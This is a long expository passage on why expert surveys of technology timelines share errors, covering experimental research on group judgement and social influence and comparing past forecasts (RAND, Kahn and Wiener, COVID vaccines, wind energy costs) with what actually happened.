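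The decomposition also shows that the spread of central forecasts understates the total uncertainty. The middle half of the economists' central forecasts for annual growth in 2030 ranged from 2.0% to 3.0%, but the median low forecast was 1.0% and the median high forecast was 4.0%. Disagreement among the economists accounts for only about a sixth of the variance in 2030 growth, and their own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

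These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the calculation uses no actual growth figures. If every economist had forecast two percentage points more growth in every scenario, all four shares would be unchanged. Karger and colleagues mention a possible shared error of this kind. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and respondents may have stayed too close to it. Doing so may also have made them agree more. The researchers say that the mixture represents the range of expert views and that they did not design it to be well calibrated.

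Stated uncertainty gives a hint about shared error, although the hint is only as good as the economists' knowledge of their own limits. If they judge their uncertainty correctly, the error variance of a typical economist is about 84% of the total in the table for 2030 growth. Disagreement, which corresponds to individual error, is about 16% of the total. Subtracting this from the 84% leaves 68% as error the economists share, and 68 divided by 84 gives an error correlation of roughly 0.8. By this rough calculation, the whole panel would be worth little more than one independent economist. This need not reflect any failing on their part, since a recession or a war before 2030 would surprise nearly all of them at once.

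### Telling bias from bad luck

The shared error b therefore includes both systematic bias and the effects of unforeseeable events. The experts may habitually forget how long regulators take, for instance, or they may have judged the evidence well before a war or a lucky discovery changed the timeline. If the surveyed experts predict 2030 and the technology arrives in 2040, either bias or an unforeseeable event could explain the delay.

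Many outcomes can separate the two, because luck runs in both directions and a systematic bias doesn't. Page's formula for the expected squared error of an average of n forecasts has a place for each:

B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov

B is the bias that persists from question to question, Var is the variance of a single forecast's error, and Cov is the covariance between two forecasters' errors. When B is zero, this equals τ² + σ²/N. The calculations above therefore assumed that surveys err early as often as late. A persistent bias would shift the whole interval.

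In a hypothetical set of fifty old surveys, each about a different technology, the technologies took on average 1.5 times as long as forecast. That is an error of 0.4 in natural logarithms, and the errors varied between surveys with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single survey could easily be off by 0.4 by chance, but the average of fifty unrelated errors has a standard error of only 0.5/√50, or 0.07. An average error of 0.4 is almost six standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Forecasters could then multiply the next survey's answer by 1.5, but they would still have to include the variation of 0.5 in the width of the forecast interval.

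This works only if luck affected each of the fifty technologies independently. One long depression could delay most of them, and the formula for the effective number of experts applies to technologies as well. With a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the fifty surveys are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones, and the average error is a little over two standard errors from zero, which is much weaker evidence of bias. Averaging across fields can also hide biases. If experts expect medical advances too early and computing advances too late, the errors may average out to zero and look like luck, although someone who examined the two fields separately could correct both biases.

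## Where shared blind spots come from

An error that all respondents share may come from a bad habit of judgement or from an event nobody could foresee, and their answers don't show which. Researchers can more easily study how people come to share errors. Experts may all lack the same fact, rely on the same few sources or reason in the same way. Their opinions may also depend on who joined the field and whom its members listen to. Psychologists have tested several of these mechanisms on questions with known answers.

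### Facts that the panel lacks

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) describe a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should say 25%. One who has seen the first toss should say 0% if it was tails and 50% if it was heads.

Suppose a thousand forecasters see the first of two fair coin tosses land heads, and each gives a 50% chance that the second will too. Whichever way it lands, they all miss by 50 percentage points in the same direction, even though none of them reasoned badly or copied anyone.

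Technology forecasters can lack a decisive fact because a company has kept it secret, because it is well known only in another discipline, or because nobody has run the experiment that would reveal it. For example, biologists might forecast when an artificial organ will be developed without knowing that a materials laboratory has already made the membrane it needs. Surveying different people could uncover the first two kinds of fact, but not the third.

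Missing facts can make a forecast too early or too late, but publishing habits may make forecasts that are too early more likely. If laboratories publish their successes but not their failures, outsiders will know most of the reasons to expect an early date and few of the reasons to expect a late one.

Facts that only some respondents know are also a problem, because averaging people's forecasts doesn't combine what they know. Suppose half of the thousand forecasters see only the first coin toss, the other half see only the second, and both land heads. Everyone puts the chance of two heads at 50%, so the average is 50%, although the group has enough information to be certain.

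Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether letting people talk solves this problem. They had 228 students, in groups of four, choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two candidates each had four good and four bad. In 18 groups, every member read all the information about the candidates, and 83% of those groups chose A.

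In the other 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. Each member read a different two, so the group could still have pooled the full information. Only seven of these groups (18%) chose A. In 21 of them, each member's description also left out most of candidate B's bad points, and support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. The students knew that other members might have information they lacked.

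Stasser and Titus attribute this to "biased sampling". Group members mention only some of what they know, and a fact that more of them know has more chances to come up. In a group of four, if each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30%. People also tend to mention facts that favour the option they already prefer.

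Later experiments found much the same. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups still mostly chose the worse option even when their members had money at stake and shared the same goal. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everybody had, but only how much they discussed the other facts affected the quality of their decisions.

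Choosing a candidate is quite different from estimating a date. Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, used a task closer to a survey. They asked groups of three to judge students from short descriptions, first individually and then together. They found that a fact has more influence on the group's judgement when more members know it beforehand. *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation* attributes this to widely known facts getting more discussion.

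Part of this effect would appear even without discussion. If learning of a certain obstacle adds 12 years to anyone's forecast, the average of three experts' forecasts rises by 12 years when all of them know about it and by 4 when only one does. In a survey of 2,000 people, an obstacle known to only 20 of them, who may be the only ones who have tried to build the technology, moves the mean by about six weeks and probably doesn't move the median at all.

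### One source counted many times

A source that everyone has read can get too much weight in a survey's average. Suppose a technology is 30 years away, but a well-known review article estimates 20. A thousand experts have read the article, and each also has some private evidence that is just as trustworthy. Each expert reasonably averages the two. The errors in the private evidence cancel out, leaving an average of 30 years, so the survey's mean is 25. The article gets half the weight in that mean, although it is only one of 1,001 equally trustworthy pieces of evidence.

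Experts can share a blind spot without having read the same article. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) derived a formula for the correlation between two judges' answers. That correlation depends on how strongly the available cues (pieces of evidence, such as a cost figure or a test result) correlate with one another, how many cues there are, how far the judges differentiate between the cues, how they weight them, and how reliable the judges are. They found that the correlation between the cues was central.

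Experts who read more widely agree more, because averaging removes the peculiarities of each article and leaves whatever the articles have in common. In a simplified example, two experts read entirely different articles, and the forecasts in any two articles have a correlation of 0.5. If each expert relies on a single article, their own forecasts also have a correlation of 0.5. If each averages five articles, the correlation rises to 0.83, and with ten it reaches 0.91.

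The experts may agree because the articles they read are right. They may also agree because one article took an assumption from another, in which case their agreement is very weak evidence. Correlated errors limit what averaging can achieve, but a high correlation between judgements doesn't prove a high correlation between errors. Broomell and Budescu also found that adding judges typically improves results faster than adding cues, so asking several experts still makes sense.

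### The same habits of reasoning

Experts with different evidence may all overlook the same factor, such as changes in funding. Suppose a technology needs 100 units of research and its field completes 4 units a year. An expert who assumes constant effort will say 25 years. If effort grows by 10% a year, the work takes only about 13 years. If effort shrinks by 5% a year, the total never exceeds 80 units, and the technology never arrives.

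Experts could disagree about how much research is needed and still all wrongly assume that the annual budget will stay flat. At 4 units of research a year, those who thought 80 units were needed would say 20 years, and those who thought 120 were needed would say 30. If the budget grew 10% a year, the correct answers would be roughly 12 and 15. Researchers are well placed to judge how much work is left, but the budget depends on governments, investors and rival projects.

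Forecasters can also share a blind spot if they use the same reference class, the set of past cases with which they compare a new one. A new medical implant might resemble earlier implants, which took decades, or consumer electronics, which took a few years. Surgeons will probably think of the implants and engineers of the electronics. A panel of only surgeons could then agree closely on a date without any of them considering electronics.

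Experts also find it easier to imagine progress with the methods they already use. Suppose the current method will take 40 years, but there are four other possible routes, each with a 2% chance per year of succeeding. Each route has only a 33% chance of success within 20 years, so an expert who considers them one at a time could reasonably dismiss every one. But if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is 80%. Considering steps one at a time can also make experts too optimistic. A plan that needs five independent steps to succeed, each with an 80% chance, has only a 33% chance of working.

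People can share a large error without any contact with one another. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in isolated cubicles answered six numerical questions about Switzerland. The geometric mean of their first answers was too low for all six, by between 12% and 55%. For the length of the border with Italy, it was 338 kilometres, less than half the true length of 734. The students hadn't yet seen anyone else's answers, so copying can't explain the error. Lorenz and colleagues say that many students had trouble choosing the right order of magnitude.

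### Who joins a field and whom its members copy

Most people don't devote a career to a technology they expect to arrive after their death. Suppose a thousand students guess when a technology will arrive, their guesses are spread evenly from 10 to 90 years, and the average, 50, is correct. If only those who guess 40 years or less go on to work on it, the average guess in the field will be 25 years. The students' errors were individual, but selecting them by opinion produces a field in which everyone guesses too early. Even if everyone in the field answered a survey, the average would still be 25 years.

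Selection can also make a field too pessimistic. The most optimistic researchers may leave for companies that forbid them to discuss their results, and surveys that recruit published authors will then tend to miss them. Experiments can't easily measure such effects because they usually assign people to groups at random.

Once people are in a field, they influence one another. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two reasons for following the crowd: believing that other people know more, and feeling uncomfortable going against them. The anonymity of a Delphi survey addresses only the discomfort.

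Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates. Students in twelve groups of twelve answered six questions, each five times. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to agree with each other.

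When students could see other students' answers, their own became much more alike, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The correct answer was also nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers scored its position from 6 (in the middle of the twelve answers) to 0 (outside them all). This score was about one point lower when students could see other answers, yet the students became more confident.

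In a published criticism, Farrell pointed out that the individual students' answers had improved, so their growing confidence might have been justified. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) answer in *Reply to Farrell* that the diversity prediction theorem implies this improvement. If a group's error stays the same while its members' answers converge, the members' average error has to fall.

Both sides are right, as a small example shows. Suppose a technology is 30 years away, and three experts estimate 10, 20 and 30 years. After seeing one another's answers, they change their estimates to 15, 20 and 25. Their average squared error falls from 167 to 117, so an expert picked at random is now more accurate on average. But the mean is still 20, and the range no longer includes 30. The exchange therefore helps someone who wants advice from a single expert, but hurts someone who uses the range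 to judge the uncertainty, as many readers of timeline surveys do.

The experiment has other limits. Lorenz and colleagues report that the group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw only the average. Most students had guessed too low, and a few very large answers had raised the average, so moving towards it brought them closer to the truth. The harm was also smaller on easier questions.

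Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) challenged the general conclusion in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They predicted, and found in experiments, that influence reliably improves a group's estimate in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. In centralised networks, influence made the estimate worse, according to Northwestern University's short summary of the study, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

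Influence can improve the average if accurate people change their minds less, a condition that Becker and colleagues discuss in *Reply to Bruggeman* (2017). If two experts say 28 and 10 years when the truth is 30, their mean is 19. The mean rises to about 21 if the first stands firm and the second moves halfway to it, but falls to about 17 if the second stands firm and the first moves halfway. People estimating the calories in a meal may well have some idea of how good their guess is, but it is much less clear that the people most stubborn about a date decades away are also the most accurate.

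The effect of social influence also depends on people's initial answers. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. When the initial answers included a few enormous ones, centralised influence, in which a few people lead the rest, tended to help because it kept those answers from dominating the average. Decentralised influence worked better when the answers were closer to a normal distribution. Timeline surveys also get many extreme answers, such as "never", but taking the median removes most of their effect without any social influence.

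Other evidence on whether social influence harms accuracy is also mixed. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* cites work in which small groups each agreed on an estimate, and the average of those estimates was clearly more accurate than the average from a large independent crowd. But if a crowd starts out biased, influence can leave its answers "more strongly peaked around the biased solution", according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. Closer agreement after people have influenced one another is therefore not evidence that accuracy has improved.

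The most influential people in a group may also have the least new information to add. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* reports experiments in which "cognitively central" members, whose information overlaps most with everybody else's, were more influential than others. If this holds in a research field, a person with unusual knowledge would find it harder to move the consensus than a person who knows what everyone knows.

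Respondents to most timeline surveys answer alone, as the Zurich students did in the first round. But many will already have seen earlier surveys and heard well-known colleagues name a date, and nobody recorded what they would have said before then. Their answers may be more like the ones the students gave in the fifth round, after seeing other people's estimates.

### What better forecasters do better

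If people can learn to forecast better, training might correct experts' blind spots. Satopää and colleagues studied how forecasters improved in a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Their model divides forecast quality into bias, information and noise. Bias is a systematic tendency to set probabilities too high or too low. Information is the variation in a person's forecasts that correlates with outcomes, and noise is the rest of the variation.

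The table below shows the differences in the coin game. The Brier scores follow from the game's rules, and the last column averages a thousand forecasters of the same type.

| Forecaster | Probability of two heads | Brier score, one forecaster | Brier score, average of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees neither toss | 25% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Sees neither toss and believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
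| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Averaging helps only the forecasters in the last row, and only if they saw different unrelated tosses. If they had all seen the same toss, their noise would be a shared error too, and their average would still score 0.25.

In the model, a real event happens if the sum of all relevant signals, past and future, is positive. Each forecaster interprets that sum. Bias is the difference between the mean of the interpretation and the mean of the true sum, and information is the covariance between the interpretation and the true sum. Noise is the interpretation's variance minus that covariance. Estimating these quantities requires forecasts of many events. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult and arguably impossible to separate noise from bias for a single event, so the model can't diagnose one survey about one technology.

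Training in probabilistic reasoning, putting people in teams, and identifying the best forecasters all improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to reduce bias. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, which summarizes the results, adds that teams also had better information on short-range questions and less bias on long-range ones. But even the long-range questions had to resolve within the tournament.

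This is less encouraging for surveys than it sounds, because averaging thousands of answers already removes much of the noise in them. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the same four researchers found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Training could therefore make each respondent noticeably more accurate while barely improving the aggregate forecast. For the same reason, one superforecaster may beat one expert by a wide margin and still have the same blind spots as the experts.

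### When experience makes experts reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposing views of expert intuition for much of their careers. Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Klein studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and people must have a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They thought that firefighting offers a fairly regular environment and that long-range political forecasting does not.

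Predicting when a distant technology will arrive meets both conditions poorly. Some parts of technological change are quite regular, such as the falling cost of products already in production. But the arrival of a new technology may depend on a discovery, a budget decision or a war, and the cues that preceded one invention may be absent before the next.

People who make long-range technology forecasts get very little feedback. A meteorologist who issues a forecast every day can check more than 7,000 of them in twenty years, while a researcher who forecasts a technology twenty years ahead has to wait that long to check one. The result may then be hard to interpret, because people can disagree about whether the technology has arrived. The field may also have changed so much that the lesson no longer applies.

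These conditions apply to intuitive judgment, so failing them doesn't make every long-range forecast worthless. An analyst who extrapolates a cost trend, for example, can test the method on old data without waiting twenty years. Most answers to the 2023 AI survey probably didn't rest on a method that could be tested this way, since few respondents had thought a great deal about the date beforehand.

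Experts know things outsiders don't, which is a fair defence of expert surveys. Kahneman and Klein note that a professional can have real skill at some parts of a job and none at others. A battery chemist may know that a promising new cell loses half its capacity after 200 charges, that two earlier fixes failed and that a published result is probably an artefact. An outsider who has read only the press release will give a date that is too early, and averaging the estimates of a thousand such outsiders won't correct the error. The chemist learned these things from experiments that produced results within days or weeks, which is the kind of feedback that builds reliable judgement.

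This knowledge is most useful for questions close to the chemist's daily work, such as which obstacles remain, whether a proposed fix could work, and what the laboratory is likely to achieve next year. When chemists agree on such questions, their agreement deserves a good deal of trust, because each has had many chances to find out that they were wrong. Their knowledge helps less with predicting how much money the field will have in 2040, whether a rival technology will make the battery pointless, or how long regulators will take. A survey that asks only for the year of arrival makes the chemist answer all these questions with a single number, which doesn't show which parts rest on experience and which are guesses.

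## How past technology forecasts compare with what happened

Researchers have compared several hundred expert forecasts with what had happened by the predicted year. Success rates ranged from 14% for one group of long-range forecasts to 76% for another. Much of that gap comes from differences in how researchers scored the forecasts.

Most of these forecasts came from individual authors or small teams. They show how hard it is to predict technology, but measuring how much error a whole panel shared requires comparing a survey's forecasts with what happened.

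### Predictions by individual authors

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made during those years with later events. Fewer than half had come true, even counting those that were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and specific expertise was not related to it at all. If that is right, an electrical engineer in 1910 would have predicted the future of electricity no better than a railway engineer. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. These findings concern individuals, not the averages of large groups.

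In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate these predictions, and the panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. The share was about 80% in computing and communication and 50% or less in every other field.

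In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight judges independently scored each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

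Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more than 45 hits, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. They may have meant only that each item had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90%. Muehlhauser thinks this unlikely, because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave some of them odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%. Each of the 100 main forecasts should therefore have had a chance above 83%. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading, and hugely overconfident if Muehlhauser is right.

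Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much more favourable result. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an intelligence officer and a description of a project by US Army officers. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted if, in any technologically developed country, a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

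Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues used a stricter rule in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). An event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38% to 39% of the forecasts for the next ten years passed this test, but only 14% of those that looked further ahead did. The 2013 study's abstract reports that quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, while expert forecasts had the highest number of events that happened at all.

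### Why the success rates can't be compared

Under the 30% rule, a 1995 forecast that a technology will exist in 2020 counts as correct if the technology arrives up to seven and a half years before or after 2020. Kott and Perconti instead counted such a forecast as correct if the technology arrived at any time up to 2020.

| The technology first exists in | Kott and Perconti's rule | Fye and colleagues' rule |
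|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Hit | Miss |
| 2018 | Hit | Hit |
| 2025 | Miss | Hit |
| Never | Miss | Miss |

A forecaster who expects a technology fifteen years too late gets full marks if the technology only has to exist by the predicted date, but none if the predicted date has to be close to the actual one. A score of 76% for "exists by 2020" is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters could have named the right year.

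A forecaster's measured accuracy depends on who judges the predictions at least as much as on the scoring rule. Supporters of the inventor Ray Kurzweil put his accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. The blogger Dan Luu checked the list of predictions that one of these supporters had cited and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

Vague wording gives judges more room to decide whether a forecast came true. One of Kahn and Wiener's items was new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills, which a generous judge could say had come true in almost any decade. Albright's judges agreed least about items like this. Kott and Perconti left out the vaguest statements, but their judges still had to guess which features a brief sentence from the 1990s implied. The judges also gave their verdicts by 2018, two years before the forecasts'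 deadline. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually adopted the prevailing verdict and gave extra consideration to those who knew the field best.

Forecasters can also raise their scores by choosing easy items. In Luu's review, the economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, mostly because he made very conservative predictions. Scores would be easier to interpret if we knew how many of the same items an ordinary informed person would have expected, but as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked experts in 1967 how likely they thought Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations were.

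Many forecasts are never scored. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reports on a large check of past forecasts that the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology did for the funder Open Philanthropy. The researchers found 761 usable forecasts of ten years or more, but for lack of time or information they could verify only 435. Of those, 152 (35%) were hits. Depending on how the unverified forecasts turned out, the hit rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 20% to 63%.

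Comparisons of forecasts with outcomes also leave out inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious limitation of their study, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee. A panel asked about a fixed list of inventions can forecast every one correctly and still miss the most important invention of the period.

Most of these checks also ignore the uncertainty that forecasters expressed. Kott and Perconti turned statements such as "it is possible, if research succeeds" into plain claims that the technology would exist. Mullins treated any probability above 60% as a prediction that the event would happen. A forecaster who gives twenty events a 65% chance each should expect about seven not to happen, but this scoring counts all seven as errors. The resulting hit rate can't measure calibration or be used to compute a Brier score.

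### The RAND panel half a century later

Bryce checked several documents, including Gordon and Helmer's 1964 survey, in which a panel expected reliable weather forecasts by 1975. The survey's panels supplied 60 of the 61 forecasts that Mullins classifies as expert forecasts. Ten of the 61 (16%) were hits under the 30% rule, the lowest rate of any forecasting method with a reasonable number of forecasts.

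Mullins compares this with a random guess, which should succeed 21% of the time. She assumed an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A twenty-year forecast succeeds if the event falls within a 13-year window, so a random guess has a 13/59, or 22%, chance of success. The average over all forecast lengths from 1 to 36 years is 21%.

The statistical test doesn't support the claim in the report's summary that every method beat this guess. Mullins tested whether each method did worse than guessing and found none that clearly did. After she removed a few extreme cases, the experts had 10 hits in 58 forecasts, while guessing should produce about 12. That difference could easily be chance, but failing to show that the experts did worse than guessing is not evidence that they did better.

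However, the benchmark is unfair to the panel in one respect, because it is calculated as if every event happens within the 59 years. Only 19 of the panel's 58 events had happened by the time of the check. If only a third of the events ever happened, randomly chosen dates would score about 7% on 20-year forecasts and 13% on 36-year forecasts. The panel's 17% looks somewhat better than chance by that standard, although five out of six forecasts still failed.

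Mullins's counts can also be used to test the idea that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are good at predicting when. The percentages below are calculated from her figures, excluding extreme cases.

| Method | Forecasts | Event happened at all | Happened on time | On time, among events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (almost all from RAND) | 58 | 33% | 17% | 53% |
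| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 50% | 31% | 63% |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 65% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 69% | 42% | 60% |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 67% | 49% | 73% |

Quantitative trend analysis again did best on timing. But here the experts did worst on whether an event would happen, the opposite of what Fye and colleagues found, probably because the expert and trend forecasts were about different things. Gordon and Helmer had asked their panel to name inventions it thought were urgently needed, and the answers included drugs that control personality. Much of the trend analysis dealt with the growth of cities, which will almost certainly reach a given size eventually. The finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen may therefore depend on the questions they are asked. The finding that trend analysis is best at predicting when has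 held up in two checks, although the same firm made both.

The RAND panel's forecasts were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. The events that did happen came an average of six years earlier than forecast, and the typical error was ten years. Some events may appear to have come early only because Bryce's researchers misread the forecasts. The panel expected a lightweight, rocket-type weapon for soldiers by 1984, but the researchers noted that the bazooka dates from 1942 and suspected they had misunderstood what the panel meant.

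The other 39 events still hadn't happened more than fifty years after the survey. Many of them have no arrival date, so their error can't be measured in years and the average leaves them out. The same problem affects Mullins's general conclusion that forecasts err early as often as late, because it covers 236 events that happened and leaves out 187 that didn't. Some of those 187 were forecasts about a particular year, such as a growth rate, and can't come true later. The rest will be later than forecast if they ever happen.

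Two other long-range forecasting efforts did better on easier tests. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 Delphi study of mental health care that predicted whether each of 18 developments would happen within thirty years. It was right about 13 of them, which coin tosses would match or beat about 5% of the time. They also cite the long-running TechCast project, which forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. In its own validation studies, the typical error for forecasts ten years ahead ranged from one year in one direction to three years in the other. That result is impressive if accurate, but TechCast apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30% adoption.

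### Vaccine experts in the summer of 2020

COVID-19 vaccines are a rare case where a survey asked specialists for a date and the outcome was known within a year. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) compares the forecasts of 28 vaccine experts with those of about 2,000 members of the public. The researchers had approached 72 experts, and the 28 answered in late June and early July 2020, by which time three vaccines had reached the last phase of testing.

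The median expert's best estimate for when a COVID-19 vaccine would be available to the general public in the USA or Canada was September or October 2021. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the results, the researcher Jonathan Kimmelman said the experts seemed to regard summer 2021 as the best case and thought it might take until 2022. American officials were talking about early 2021.

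Every American state had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April 2021. The experts had typically expected this to take about fifteen months, but it took less than ten. That was earlier than even their best case, which suggests a shared error. Their estimate was too long by a factor of about 1.5, which is no larger than the typical shared error of 1.65 in the earlier worked example, so a reader who had allowed for an error of that size would not have been surprised.

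The experts had also given a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked. Pfizer announced preliminary results showing 90% efficacy on 9 November 2020, according to *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. This one success is consistent with a 40% chance of failure, but the median date was not based on such good news.

The public predicted the date about as well as the experts. The median American said August 2021 and the median Canadian September, both slightly closer to the truth. Many members of the public may have picked up the experts' view from the news, though their individual answers varied much more. But when Kane and colleagues asked about setbacks, the experts' knowledge seemed to help. The public gave a 59% chance that regulators would later attach their most serious safety warning to the first widely used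 vaccine, while the experts gave 30%. The date also depended on emergency funding and on how fast factories could work.

Some doctors who were not vaccine specialists were even more pessimistic. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, a 2020 international survey, 23% of respondents expected that there would never be a useful vaccine.

Kane and colleagues pointed out in their first account of the survey, *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020), that past experience with vaccines might be a poor guide because the research effort was unprecedented. This makes the case a hard test for experts, and an unusual one, since few technologies get that much money and urgency. The experts' excessive caution about this vaccine therefore doesn't imply that experts are usually too cautious.

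### Wind power and other energy costs

Surveys about energy costs are a more ordinary test of expert forecasts. Experts estimate how much a technology will cost rather than when it will exist, but their answers are easy to turn into dates because the industry reaches each cost level in a particular year.

In 2015 Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 of the world's leading wind-power experts for *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*. The median expert expected the cost of wind electricity to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm, and by 35% to 41% by 2050, according to Berkeley Lab's *Experts anticipate significant continued reductions in wind energy costs* (2016). The experts also gave a low-cost case, with a 10% chance that costs would end up lower, and a high-cost case, with a 10% chance that they would end up higher.

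Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) checked these answers with a second survey five years later, in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. They report that between 2014 and 2019 costs fell by 28% to 36% on land and by 28% to 49% at sea. Costs had fallen in five years by roughly as much as experts had expected over sixteen years. Both on land and at sea, they were below even the median expert's low-cost case.

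A well-calibrated group will see costs fall below its 10% case one time in ten, so this might have been bad luck. Onshore and offshore wind farms also share many suppliers and lenders, so the two misses are not fully independent evidence. Wiser and colleagues add that five years is perhaps too short a time to judge long-term forecasts, but they still conclude that experts may understate uncertainty.

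They also looked for the causes. Interest rates and steel prices fell, changes that respondents had been told to ignore, but correcting for them narrows the gap for onshore wind by only about 5% of the cost. Governments increasingly made wind companies compete in auctions, which may have put more pressure on prices than the experts expected. The experts correctly expected larger turbines to be the main source of savings, but turbines grew faster than they predicted. They had thought that the typical offshore turbine would grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030. By 2019 it had already reached 7.0, close to half of the expected growth in less than a third of the time.

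Extrapolating past trends would not have produced better forecasts of wind power costs. Engineers often describe a cost trend by its learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity ever installed doubles. With a learning rate of 20%, a cost of 100 falls to 80 after one doubling and to 64 after two. Onshore wind had a learning rate of 35% to 46% between 2014 and 2019, two to four times its long-term rate. Some studies had found that offshore wind costs rose until 2014, so extrapolating that trend would have predicted further increases, whereas the experts at least foresaw that the trend would change.

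For onshore wind, respondents who knew the whole system rather than a single component, or who knew several regions, tended to be more accurate. For offshore wind, the same was true of a group the researchers had classed in advance as leading experts. The more accurate respondents had also forecast lower costs and a wider gap between their median and low-cost cases. This pattern is hard to interpret, because costs then fell sharply, which would make any optimist look skilful.

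When Wiser and colleagues repeated their survey in 2020 with 140 experts, the cost forecasts for 2050 were about 50% lower than those made in 2015. The researchers had also changed the questionnaire. In 2015 respondents saw a default figure for current costs that they could leave unchanged, which may have anchored their forecasts to it. In 2020 all respondents had to supply their own figure.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, extended the comparison to six energy technologies. They compared past forecasts from experts and from two simple models with actual costs in 2019. One model used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The other used a version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The models' median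 forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained the actual costs more often.

All the methods, however, underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. The models did not predict this change because they extend past trends, and the experts did not predict it either. For costs in 2030, the experts' ranges are again generally narrower than the models'.

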